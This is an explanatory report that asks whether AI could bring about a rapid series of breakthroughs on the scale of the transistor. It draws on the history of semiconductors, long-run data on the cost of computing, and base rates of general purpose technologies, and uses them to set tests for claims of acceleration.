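# Could AI produce a rapid run of breakthroughs on the scale of the transistor?

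## State the claim so that it can be tested

The transistor is a small semiconductor device that switches or amplifies an electric current. The integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip. Together they made cheap digital computing possible, which changed products and working methods in industries unrelated to electronics. Economists call a technology with such widespread effects a general purpose technology, and they usually include steam power and electricity in that category. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another example. Some heads of AI companies, and some researchers outside the companies, expect much more. They think AI systems will do scientific research well enough to produce a series of inventions as important as the transistor, within years rather than generations, and that each will make the next one easier.

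By the summer of 2026 some of them spoke as though this had begun. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk uses nearly the same words. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and adds that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Nobody can test Altman's claim as it stands, because he gives no date and names no outcome that would count against it.

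### Three separate claims

Altman (2025) also made the comparison with the transistor. In *Three Observations*, a February post on his blog, he suggested that AI may play the part in the economy that the transistor played, as "a big scientific discovery that scales well" and spreads into nearly every industry. He added that people give little thought to transistors or the firms that make them, and that the gains are very widely spread. The post opens with a list of the tools on which human progress rests (electricity, the transistor, the computer, the internet) and places AI next on it. This report calls this the single-technology claim because it treats AI as one technology.

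A few paragraphs later, Altman expects scientific progress to become much faster, and thinks this may surpass every other effect of AI. Here AI helps to produce the breakthroughs, rather than just being one of them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post, Altman suggested a rough rate, with perhaps a major breakthrough in materials science one year and a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer the next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider it probable that AI will compress a century of technical progress into less than ten years. We call this the many-breakthroughs claim.

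In the June post, Altman also claimed that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating" because existing AI tools already help researchers find new insights and build better AI. He called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. If he is right, each advance speeds up the next.

Any of the three claims could be true without the others. AI could spread through every industry, as the electric motor did, without making scientists much faster at finding the next equally important technology. Or it could help produce ten great inventions in the 2030s by finishing work that people had already half done, after which the pace would slow again. Evidence for one claim may therefore not support another. For instance, the fact that AI gets cheaper every year is directly relevant to the single-technology claim but only remotely relevant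 to acceleration.

### What makes a technology "general purpose"

The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*. The two economists complained that growth models could not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of yet another electronic gadget, and they proposed three properties that set a handful of technologies apart:

- **Pervasiveness.** Many industries use the technology as an input, because it performs some generic function that a large share of all products and production systems need.
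- **Room for improvement.** Continued effort and learning make it perform that function more and more efficiently, so that costs fall for its users and new users find it worth adopting.
- **Innovational complementarities.** When the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive, and innovation in those industries in turn makes it more rewarding to improve the technology.

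The electric motor illustrates the last of these, which is the least obvious. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand near the engine, grouped by how much power they drew. Small electric motors let the owner put each machine wherever the work required. Much of the gain beyond cheaper power came from redesigning the factory, which was an innovation by the motor's users.

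Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main example from their own time is semiconductors, whose generic function they identify as binary logic. Almost any system works through steps that turn an input into an output, and a circuit of simple on-off elements can carry out most of those steps. Accounting looked like computing from the start, but few people foresaw that the use of these circuits would spread as far as mixing fuel and air in car engines. Chips also improved, from a handful of components in the early 1960s to about a million by the early 1990s. The complementary innovation came from users such as the banks, which wrote most of their own transaction software and rebuilt their procedures around it.

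A transistor-scale breakthrough is an invention that became a general purpose technology or the basis for one. Even with this definition, the count depends on where one technology ends and the next begins. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as separate historical examples, but a historian might count them as one. Anyone who credits AI with five breakthroughs in a decade has to divide past technologies just as finely before comparing.

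The definition does not imply acceleration. Complementarities make research more productive in the industries that *use* the technology, but this does not necessarily make the next general purpose technology arrive sooner. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect progress along any one technological course to run into steep diminishing returns, meaning that each advance takes more research than the last, until a scientific breakthrough opens another course. They mention in a footnote that inventing one part of a technology can lower the cost of inventing the next part, but they leave this effect out of their analysis. So a proof that AI has all three properties would settle the single-technology claim but not the other two.

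### One-off speed-up and acceleration

Suppose the world produces one transistor-scale breakthrough per period, and AI begins to contribute in period 2. The table shows four ways events could unfold. All the numbers are invented.

| Breakthroughs per period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One-off speed-up, sudden | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
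| One-off speed-up, gradual | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

A one-off speed-up raises the pace of breakthroughs to a new level, where it stays, while in an acceleration the pace keeps rising. Early totals are a poor guide to which is under way. After three periods, the sudden speed-up has produced nine breakthroughs and the acceleration only seven. The gradual speed-up and the acceleration are identical until period 4. A real one-off speed-up would probably be gradual, because laboratories take years to adopt new tools, so a pace that rises while AI is still spreading through research is equally consistent with a one-off speed-up and an acceleration.

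A one-off speed-up can be large. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 replayed at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. Institutions would struggle badly in such a decade. But the speed-up stays at ten times throughout, and nothing in the replay makes it grow.

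The word "pace" is also ambiguous. Altman writes that progress will keep accelerating, and a few paragraphs later that humanity is climbing "one smooth curve" of exponential progress. On an exponential curve, the absolute gain grows every year while the percentage gain stays the same, so steady exponential growth counts as acceleration only by the absolute measure. The percentage measure is stricter and more useful here. Pace therefore means the percentage growth rate where technology has a measurable level, and the number of breakthroughs per period where one can only count. The two agree if each breakthrough multiplies what industry can do by roughly the same factor.

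### Where the idea comes from

The acceleration claim is much older than the AI systems that revived interest in it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces its background to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

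Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute his argument, because the argument includes no date and, more importantly, no quantity. It doesn't specify how *much* better a machine's successor would be, or whether the improvements would grow or shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to Good and uses "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion.

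In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the missing quantity in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could improve very quickly. Hanson replied that powerful tools usually depend on thousands of small insights from a large community.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later sorted the possible outcomes by how much improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. His categories match the table fairly well. In a "fizzle", the returns shrink so fast that life goes on much as before. In a "combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, the world economy shifts to a higher growth rate, perhaps doubling in somewhere between a month and a year, which would be a gradual but colossal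 one-off speed-up. The AI's own improvement keeps driving further improvement on short timescales only in an "explosion".

Yudkowsky also warns against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general speed-up of technology or the economy, though people call both "the singularity". Good's argument is about machines that design better machines. Getting from there to new materials, energy sources and medicines takes further steps, each of which could fail.

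### A test for each claim

**The single-technology claim** is the easiest to test because its definition supplies the criteria. It requires that firms in most industries use AI routinely, that the cost of AI of a given quality keeps falling, and that those firms introduce products and ways of working that depend on it, rather than doing the old work with fewer people. The test may take about thirty years, judging by the electric motor, which supplied less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930. Thirty years from late 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the first ChatGPT, would be the early 2050s, though some evidence could come much sooner. The evidence on cost is already favourable. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell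 about 500-fold in under three years. The claim would be false if AI stopped improving when only a few industries, including software, relied on it. It would also be false if AI reached most industries without changing how fast they innovate.

**The many-breakthroughs claim** needs a number and a deadline, and any choice is partly arbitrary. Altman's rate of one a year would mean ten in a decade. A lower threshold is five in the ten years to the end of 2036, provided that five is clearly more than arrived in a typical decade before AI. Each breakthrough would have to meet the same definition that the transistor met. One of Altman's own examples, "solving high-energy physics", might not meet it, because it would be a great scientific achievement but might not found an industry. AI would also have to have done some part of the work without which the invention would have come years later, so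 drafting a grant application would not count.

Pervasiveness takes decades to show, so in 2036 an observer could check only for early signs, such as a working product, falling costs and use in several unrelated industries. If five inventions show those signs, the claim is provisionally true. If none or only one does, it is false for that decade. If two to four do, people could reasonably disagree about the result.

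**The acceleration claim** takes longest to test. The test needs at least three successive periods after AI systems have taken over most research work, because before then a gradual one-off speed-up looks the same as acceleration. Each period must be long enough to contain several breakthroughs, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If breakthroughs arrive randomly and independently, at an average of two per period, about one period in seven will have four or more with no change in the underlying pace, so a single doubling is weak evidence. If AI does most research from 2030 (an assumption made only for the arithmetic) and each period lasts five years, the test would be complete in about 2045. The periods could be far shorter if the pace increased explosively.

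The test must also consider what causes the acceleration. Spending on computers and laboratories can raise the pace of breakthroughs for as long as the spending grows, without any help from earlier breakthroughs. If the claim is true, the pace should keep rising even when spending grows no faster than before. The claim would be false if the pace levelled off for two periods in a row while research effort, the combined work of people and AI systems, kept growing.

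We can make a provisional judgment now, rather than wait until 2045, if we take the questions in the right order. The first is how large a change the transistor and the integrated circuit brought about, and how quickly, which sets the size of breakthrough to count. The second is how often inventions of that size have arrived without AI, and whether one tended to lead to the next. This gives the normal pace and shows whether it has ever been self-reinforcing. The third is how much more research a faster pace would require, given diminishing returns, and whether AI can supply it by repeatedly speeding up AI research. The answer is an upper limit until we allow for experiments, factories and customers, which may not move faster just because the thinking does. The last is what AI systems have discovered so far, which means little without a standard to compare it with.

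## Measure what the transistor and the integrated circuit changed

Before the transistor, electronics depended on vacuum tubes. In a tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, which cross an airless glass bulb to a metal plate. A small voltage on a wire grid between the filament and the plate controls how many get across, so the tube can amplify a weak signal or act as a switch. But the filament uses power even when the tube is idle, and it eventually burns out like a light bulb.

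This hardly mattered in equipment with few tubes. Jack Kilby, who built the first integrated circuit, described how the number of tubes grew in his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000). A destroyer built in 1937 carried 60 tubes, and destroyers in 1952 had more than 3,200. ENIAC, the world's fastest computer in 1946, had over 17,000, weighed 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and drew 174 kilowatts. Engineers could design bigger machines, but with tubes these would have been too large, hot and unreliable to use.

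### From germanium to silicon

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, wanted something better than tubes for its network. The Computer History Museum's *IC at fifty* (2009) dates the search to 1945, when the physicist William Shockley tried to control the current in a semiconductor with an outside electric field. Semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, conduct electricity better than insulators but worse than metals. Shockley's device failed. John Bardeen suspected that electrons at the surface were blocking the field, and he and Walter Brattain began to study them. On 16 December 1947 they held two closely spaced gold contacts against a slab of high-purity germanium. The voltage on one contact controlled the current through the other, and the device amplified a signal up to 100 times. This device, the point-contact transistor, needed neither a filament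 nor a vacuum.

The contacts were delicate, and Shockley doubted that anyone could mass-produce them reliably. He also resented having missed the discovery, and in January 1948 he worked out a sturdier design. Traces of some impurities give a semiconductor spare electrons (n-type material), while traces of others leave it short of electrons (p-type). Shockley's junction transistor has three layers of alternating type, such as n-p-n. A small current into the thin middle layer controls a much larger current through all three.

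Shockley published the theory of the junction transistor in 1949, but nobody had crystals pure and uniform enough to make the device in quantity. Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist, built his own crystal-growing equipment with little support from his managers. He used a technique from 1917, dipping a seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly drawing it out. By 1951, junction transistors made this way outperformed the best point-contact ones.

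Germanium transistors leaked current when switched off, which is a serious fault in a computer, and worked only between 0 and 70°C. Silicon transistors work from –55 to 125°C. But silicon took chemists longer to purify, because it melts at 1,415°C, almost 500 degrees higher than germanium, and reacts with nearly every other material. Morris Tanenbaum made a silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954, but Bell Labs judged the method unsuitable for commercial production. Teal had by then moved to Texas Instruments, where his team made a silicon transistor in April. In May he announced that silicon transistors were on sale.

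Bell Labs then developed two more techniques. In diffusion, impurities from a gas soak into hot silicon to a depth the maker can control precisely. In oxide masking, a film of silicon dioxide keeps the impurities out of chosen areas. Manufacturers used diffusion to make "mesa" transistors, etching away the surrounding silicon to leave a small plateau. The etching exposed the edge of the junction, where current leaked and made the transistor unstable, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of planar technology* explains.

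In December 1957, Jean Hoerni, a physicist at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote down a solution, which was to leave the oxide on the silicon permanently to protect the junctions underneath. Most engineers thought the oxide might be contaminated and had to come off, and Fairchild was busy getting its first products to market, according to the Computer History Museum's online exhibit *1959*. Hoerni returned to the idea when a possible reliability problem arose in the guidance computer of the Minuteman I missile, according to a gallery guide from the museum (2017). His planar process, patented from 1959, produced flat, sealed transistors. It also formed a whole wafer of transistors together in one sequence of steps, which IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* compares to printing.

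### Why wiring had become the limit

Small, cool-running transistors let engineers design circuits with far more parts, all of which had to be connected. Engineers called this the "tyranny of numbers". The University of Illinois' *Integrated Circuit* uses the phrase for the problem of joining huge numbers of separate parts cheaply and reliably.

Suppose a computer has 10,000 parts with two soldered joints each, and one joint in 10,000 is bad. The machine would average two bad joints and have about a 14% chance of having none. With 100,000 parts, it would average 20 bad joints, and the chance of having none would be about one in 500 million. Because the faults are in the joints, better transistors wouldn't help. Cheaper transistors would help only a little, since the labour cost of assembly would still grow with the number of parts.

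Most attempted solutions made the separate parts smaller or easier for machines to assemble. In the early 1950s the British engineer Geoff Dummer suggested making a whole circuit as a single solid block, but he didn't explain how. A manufacturer tried to make one for him in 1956 and failed. Kilby thought this was partly because it used the older type of transistor, with layers grown into the crystal. Most transistors of the time had their electrodes on different faces, so connecting several on one piece of crystal was impractical.

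Kilby joined Texas Instruments in May 1958 and had not yet earned any holiday, so he was still at work when most of the staff left for the summer break. In July he wrote in his notebook that one chip could hold resistors, capacitors and transistors if they were all semiconductor devices. Semiconductor resistors and capacitors were worse than ordinary ones and cost more as separate parts, but they could share a manufacturing process with the transistors. On 12 September he demonstrated a working oscillator on a sliver of germanium less than half an inch long, cut from a wafer of diffused transistors that the company already had.

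Kilby had put his circuit's components on one chip, but thin wires, bonded on individually, still connected them. On 23 January 1959, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of the planar IC*, Robert Noyce of Fairchild saw how to get rid of these wires. Hoerni's oxide is an insulator, so Noyce could lay thin aluminium lines on top of it and let them touch the silicon only where he wanted a connection. Jay Last's team at Fairchild built the first planar integrated circuit in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum. From then on, one manufacturing step made all the connections on a chip, whether it had ten or ten thousand.

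Kilby remembered "tremendous criticism" of the integrated circuit in 1959. One objection was that too few chips would work. Fewer than one in ten transistors coming off the production line worked properly, so if failures were independent, fewer than one in a hundred chips with two transistors would have worked. Kilby admitted that this objection was hard to answer because it was basically true. Manufacturing then improved, and by 1965 ordinary integrated circuits had yields (the share that work) comparable to those of single transistors.

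### What military and space buyers contributed

Few commercial customers had a reason to buy the first chips. Kilby remembered Digital Equipment Corporation, a maker of small computers, as a very early user. But Gordon Bell, who ran engineering there, wrote in a draft chapter, *Technology Push* (1978), that the company passed over the earliest integrated circuits because they were no improvement on the separate transistors it already used. Bell was describing his own company's decision, so his account is probably more reliable.

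Military and space agencies, by contrast, would pay a great deal to save weight or prevent a failure in flight. The designers of the Apollo guidance computer were the first to commit a production computer to integrated circuits on a single piece of silicon. Kilby called Apollo and the Minuteman missile the turning point because their use of the chip was such a visible endorsement. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) supports his account. In it, Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, wrote that integration was already almost mandatory for new military systems, some of which could not meet their limits on size, weight and reliability without it.

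The military therefore helped mainly by buying chips at prices that other buyers would not yet pay and by setting demanding specifications. It did not invent the chip, and Texas Instruments already had a commercial reason to look for one. But without military orders, manufacturers would have had less practice making chips in the early 1960s, and the fall in cost that won over commercial buyers would probably have started later.

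### The MOS transistor and the microprocessor

Shockley's 1945 idea first worked in 1960, as the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. A metal electrode, the gate, sits on a thin layer of oxide above the silicon. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the surface underneath and opens a path for current between two contacts. The idea took 15 years to work because chemists first had to learn to grow a clean oxide on silicon, which neutralised most of the surface electrons that had made Shockley's attempt fail. MOS transistors are simple and small, so they pack densely. The first commercial MOS chips came out in 1964.

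The microprocessor puts a computer's central processor, the part that carries out instructions, on one chip. Stanley Mazor, who helped design the first one at Intel, describes its origin in *The History of the Microcomputer* (1995). In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel for eight specialised chips for a desktop calculator. Intel had only two designers to spare. Mazor's colleague Ted Hoff instead proposed a small general-purpose computer that a program in memory would turn into a calculator.

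Everyone in the industry expected a computer on a chip eventually, but in 1970 a chip could hold only about 2,000 transistors, and a conventional processor needed about ten times as many. Hoff and Mazor designed a much weaker computer instead of waiting for denser chips. Mazor compares it to a golf cart at a time when people knew only vans. It handled four binary digits at a time rather than the usual 16, and it used about 2,200 transistors.

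The design needed two recent advances in MOS technology. The first was a process, developed by Fairchild in about 1967, for making gates from silicon rather than metal, which cut a chip's area roughly in half. The second was a memory cell that stored each binary digit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. It also halved the space needed, but the charge faded within about five milliseconds, so the circuit had to keep renewing it. Packaging also limited the design. A case with 14 metal pins cost about a dollar and one with 48 pins about ten, so the designers fit all the chip's connections into 16 pins.

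Intel advertised the chip in November 1971. It sold for under $100 in quantity and could add numbers about as fast as an IBM computer that cost $100,000 in 1960, though it still needed memory and other parts. Military funding mattered less this time. The American armed forces were sponsoring projects at Raytheon and RCA to build full 16-bit processors from eight to twelve chips, but Mazor reports that few projects of that kind succeeded.

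### Moore's forecast

Moore's 1965 paper is famous for a prediction about how many components would fit on a chip, but his argument was about cost. A chip costs roughly the same to make and package however many components it carries, so adding components spreads the cost. It also increases the risk that one of them is faulty and ruins the chip:

cost per component = cost per chip ÷ (components per chip × yield)

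Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip costs $10. With ten components and a 90% yield, each good component costs $1.11. With 50 components and a 60% yield, it costs 33 cents, and with 200 components and a 5% yield, it costs $1. There is always a number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest, and that number grows as manufacturing improves. Moore put it at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975, which means doubling every year. He also expected home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications.

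Moore based his forecast on five data points from 1959 to 1964, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* explains. It held up well for five years, judging by Mazor's figure of 2,000 transistors in 1970. A rival forecast, made at Texas Instruments in 1966, had put the number at about 10,000 by 1970. Moore's figure for 1975 was too high for processors, since Intel's 8086 of 1978 had only about 30,000 transistors. Memory chips came closer because their repetitive patterns need less wiring. Moore lowered his estimate in 1975, and people now usually quote "Moore's law" as a doubling every 18 to 24 months. Sustaining it required ever more researchers, and we calculate how many in a later section.

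The number of transistors on a chip can grow faster than what a customer gets for a dollar. Bell estimates that in the 1970s the density of memory chips doubled every year, but the cost of storing one bit halved only every two years. At those rates, density grows about a thousandfold over a decade, while the storage a dollar buys grows 32-fold.

### Did the cost of computing fall faster after the transistor?

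*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, contains the longest record of the cost of computation. It covers clerks with pencils, mechanical calculators and electronic computers up to 2006. Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He divided each machine's yearly cost, including the cost of capital, by its estimated speed in these units. No single speed test was used throughout the century and a half, so he linked several, from addition speed to modern benchmark programs.

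Nordhaus then fitted a trend that could change slope every ten years from 1945. The table converts his rates into the time the inflation-adjusted cost took to halve.

| Period | Main technology in new machines | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Clerks, mechanical and electromechanical calculators | Over a century |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Transistors | 20 months |
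| 1965–75 | Transistors, increasingly on integrated circuits | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Integrated circuits and early microprocessors | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 14 months |

The cost of computing started to fall steeply in about 1945, before anyone had made a transistor. Nordhaus estimated that the break most likely came in 1944, though he could not rule out the years on either side. The cause was the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers, which at that time used vacuum tubes. The fall did not speed up when computers with transistors arrived in the mid-1950s, or when integrated circuits arrived in the 1960s. If anything it slowed slightly, but the changes in those two decades are well within statistical error. The only later acceleration he could detect with confidence started in 1985, 14 years after the microprocessor.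 Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.

His estimates for machines before 1945 are rough, and some sources disagree by a factor of three. An error that size is too small to create or hide a break this large.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton tracked the cost of computing to 2022, using the prices and benchmark scores of processor chips rather than whole computers. Their rates imply that the cost halved about every 18 months in 2000–05 and every 40 months in 2005–15. One reason for the slowdown is that, from about 2004, shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use in proportion, so faster chips would have overheated. In 2015–22 the average halving time for ordinary processors across four benchmarks was over 20 years. That average is distorted by one benchmark on which costs rose, and the other three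 give about eight years. For graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work, the halving time was a little under four years.

### Other measures give other dates

Nordhaus points out that his series omits size, reliability and portability. These were the main selling points of both inventions.

Transistors used far less power than vacuum tubes. ENIAC used about 10 watts per tube. TRADIC, which Bell Labs built for the US Air Force in 1954, ran about 700 transistors and over 10,000 diodes on less than 100 watts, or about a seventh of a watt per transistor, roughly a 70-fold drop. The comparison is crude because the machines had different designs, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

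The transistor made computers smaller, and the integrated circuit made them smaller still. ENIAC took up about a cubic foot per vacuum tube. In 1965, Moore calculated that the precision manufacturers had already achieved would allow a quarter of a million components per square inch. *Computer Engineering*, the book that grew out of Bell's draft, describes a drastic reduction in size when computer makers switched from separate transistors to integrated circuits, because one chip could replace a whole circuit module.

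There is no comparable long data series for reliability, but the best evidence suggests that the gains came from the planar process and the integrated circuit. Moore reported that in the Apollo programme complete circuits on a chip failed no more often than the best individual transistors. If so, the other parts and the wiring between them added almost no failures, which solved the problem in the soldering example.

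So the transistor changed the trends in power and size, but not the trend in the cost of computing. Someone could make it look minor by citing only cost, or major by citing only power or size.

A more important limitation of the smooth cost curve is that it shows what happened with the transistor, not what would have happened without it. Kilby's figures suggest that tube computers were close to a practical limit on size and heat, and the last ones in Nordhaus's data date from 1961. If tubes had been the only option, the fall in cost would probably have slowed during the 1950s. The transistor may have kept an existing trend going rather than started a faster one, and the integrated circuit may have done the same when wiring became the limit. AI could likewise produce a series of transistor-scale breakthroughs without changing the overall rate of progress, because each one replaces a technology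 that is nearing its limits. That would support the many-breakthroughs claim but not the acceleration claim.

### The yardstick

The table lists the main steps, dated by the first working device or, for the junction transistor, by the year it overtook its predecessor.

| Invention | Earlier idea | Date | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-contact transistor | – | 1947 | – |
| Junction transistor | 1948 | 1951 | 4 |
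| Silicon transistor | – | 1954 | 3 |
| Integrated circuit | Early 1950s | 1958 | 4 |
| Planar process | 1957 | 1959 | 1 |
| MOS transistor | 1945 | 1960 | 1 |
| Microprocessor | 1969 | 1971 | 11 |

The table lists seven inventions in 24 years, but some of them, such as the silicon transistor and the planar process, only improved a general purpose technology that already existed. A strict count of transistor-scale breakthroughs gives one, semiconductor electronics, and a generous count gives three: the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor. All seven inventions amount to about three per decade from a single productive field, without AI.

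The seven inventions came four years apart on average, but very unevenly. Four came between 1954 and 1960, and the next on the list came 11 years later. An observer in 1960 could easily have mistaken the cluster for an acceleration.

**Size of the gain.** On Nordhaus's trend, the cost of computing fell about 20,000-fold between 1947 and 1971, and about another 50-million-fold between 1971 and 2006. Most of the gain therefore came after the last invention in the table, from decades of improving existing devices. Kilby's figures show a similar fall in component prices. A single transistor cost about $10 in 1958, and in 2000 the same money bought a chip with over 100 million of them.

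A fair comparison must therefore look at inventions at the same age. Ten years after the first transistor, Kilby's previous employer, Centralab, was selling small quantities of transistor amplifiers, mostly for hearing aids, at a marginal profit. Six years after the first integrated circuit, only a few adventurous companies had put one in a commercial product. Similarly modest sales at that age would not rule out an AI-era invention as a breakthrough on the same scale.

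Candidates also should not have to match computing's long-run gains. Nordhaus compares computing with electricity, whose price fell by 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, or about 20-fold in total. The price of computing power fell by 47% a year relative to wages over the six decades after the Second World War, or more than a trillionfold in total. Electricity is still a general purpose technology, so a 20-fold gain over 50 years, combined with use in most industries, is a more reasonable threshold.

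## Count how often inventions of this size arrive

A base rate is how often something normally happens. Here it is the number of transistor-scale breakthroughs in a typical decade before AI could contribute. Calculating it takes only a list of such inventions and the number of years the list covers. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which inventions belong on the list.

### A list of 24 technologies

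In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar identified 24 general purpose technologies from the last 10,000 years. To qualify, a technology had to meet four criteria: be a single, recognisable, generic technology; start with much room for improvement and eventually be widely used across the economy; have many different uses; and have many spillover effects, creating opportunities for other technologies.

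These criteria are close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three properties, so the list is suitable for counting transistor-scale breakthroughs. It includes ways of organising work as well as devices. The table groups the entries by period.

| Period | Technologies | Number | Average years per technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000–1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 | 1,100 |
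| 1000 BC–AD 1400 | Water wheel | 1 | 2,400 |
| 1400–1700 | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 | 150 |
| 18th century | Steam engine, factory system | 2 | 50 |
| 19th century | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 | 25 |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 | 14 |
| 21st century so far | Nanotechnology | 1 | – |

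The dates are rough. Printing is down for the 16th century, for example, although Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s.

The average gap shrank from over a thousand years to 14, which looks like an acceleration that began long before AI. But the last step, from four technologies in the 19th century to seven in the 20th, is weak evidence of acceleration. If each of the 11 technologies were equally likely to fall in either century, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur more than half the time. The only 21st-century entry is nanotechnology, which was still largely a promise when the book came out in 2005. So the list cannot show whether the gap has kept shrinking since 1900.

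### How the count can mislead

Recency can make the count of recent inventions too high or too low. It can be too high because historians know far more about the last two centuries than about the Bronze Age, and because recent technologies can get onto a list for what people expect from them. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, still describes biotechnology and nanotechnology as "emerging". In its account, hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics of a general purpose technology, but nobody has yet made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. The count can be too low because there has not been enough time for the effects of some recent inventions to become clear. Bekar and his co-authors think the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one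 by 1990.

The count depends on how finely the list divides technologies. It counts the motor vehicle and the aeroplane separately from the internal combustion engine, the internet separately from the computer, and lean production separately from mass production. Merging each of these with its parent technology would cut the 20th-century total from seven to three. But the list also puts the whole series of inventions from the transistor to the microprocessor under one entry, the computer, so anyone who counts the transistor and the integrated circuit as two breakthroughs needs a higher base rate than seven a century.

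Experts disagree about how many inventions to count as general purpose technologies. According to Bekar and colleagues, some scholars accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information technology. That is about one a century. Bekar and colleagues prefer a longer list because they want to study how several such technologies interact, and their criteria would add the laser, which is not among the 24. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing the 2005 book, asked why ships qualify but the screw does not, although almost every machine contains screws. He also asked why the list includes the wheel but not the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever. Bekar and colleagues accept that general purpose technologies differ from others only by degree, so some cases will always be arguable.

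Farming and writing changed how entire societies lived, while lean production, a method of cutting waste and stock that Japanese carmakers developed, mainly changed how companies ran their factories. If a list includes smaller changes as it approaches the present, the gaps between inventions will shrink even if the true pace is constant. AI makes this problem worse, because people often call a discovery a breakthrough on the day its makers announce it.

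These problems probably exaggerate the long-run acceleration, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Even the merged count has three entries in the 20th century, compared with eight in the ten thousand years before 1400. The earlier period would need about 300 entries to match the 20th-century rate.

### What to expect in a normal decade

Seven technologies a century is an average of 0.7 per decade. The simplest model of how they arrive is a Poisson process, in which events happen at random and independently, at a constant average rate. If the average per decade is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* arrivals is

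P(*k*) = *m*<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>–*m*</sup> ÷ *k*!

With *m* = 0.7, a decade has about a 50% chance of no arrivals, 35% of one, 12% of two, and 3% of three or more. The next table repeats the calculation for faster paces and adds the chance of five or more, the threshold set earlier for the many-breakthroughs claim.

| Pace | Average per decade | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
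|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 3% | 0.08% |
| Three times normal | 2.1 | 35% | 6% |
| Five times normal | 3.5 | 68% | 27% |
| Ten times normal | 7 | 97% | 83% |

At ten times the normal pace, a decade would bring as many breakthroughs as the whole 20th century. At least five in a decade would be strong evidence that the pace had risen, since at the normal pace only about one decade in 1,300 would have that many. Fewer than five would not prove that AI had made no difference, because even if AI tripled the pace, which would be an enormous change, the decade would probably fall short. The pace has to be nearly seven times normal before at least five breakthroughs become more likely than not.

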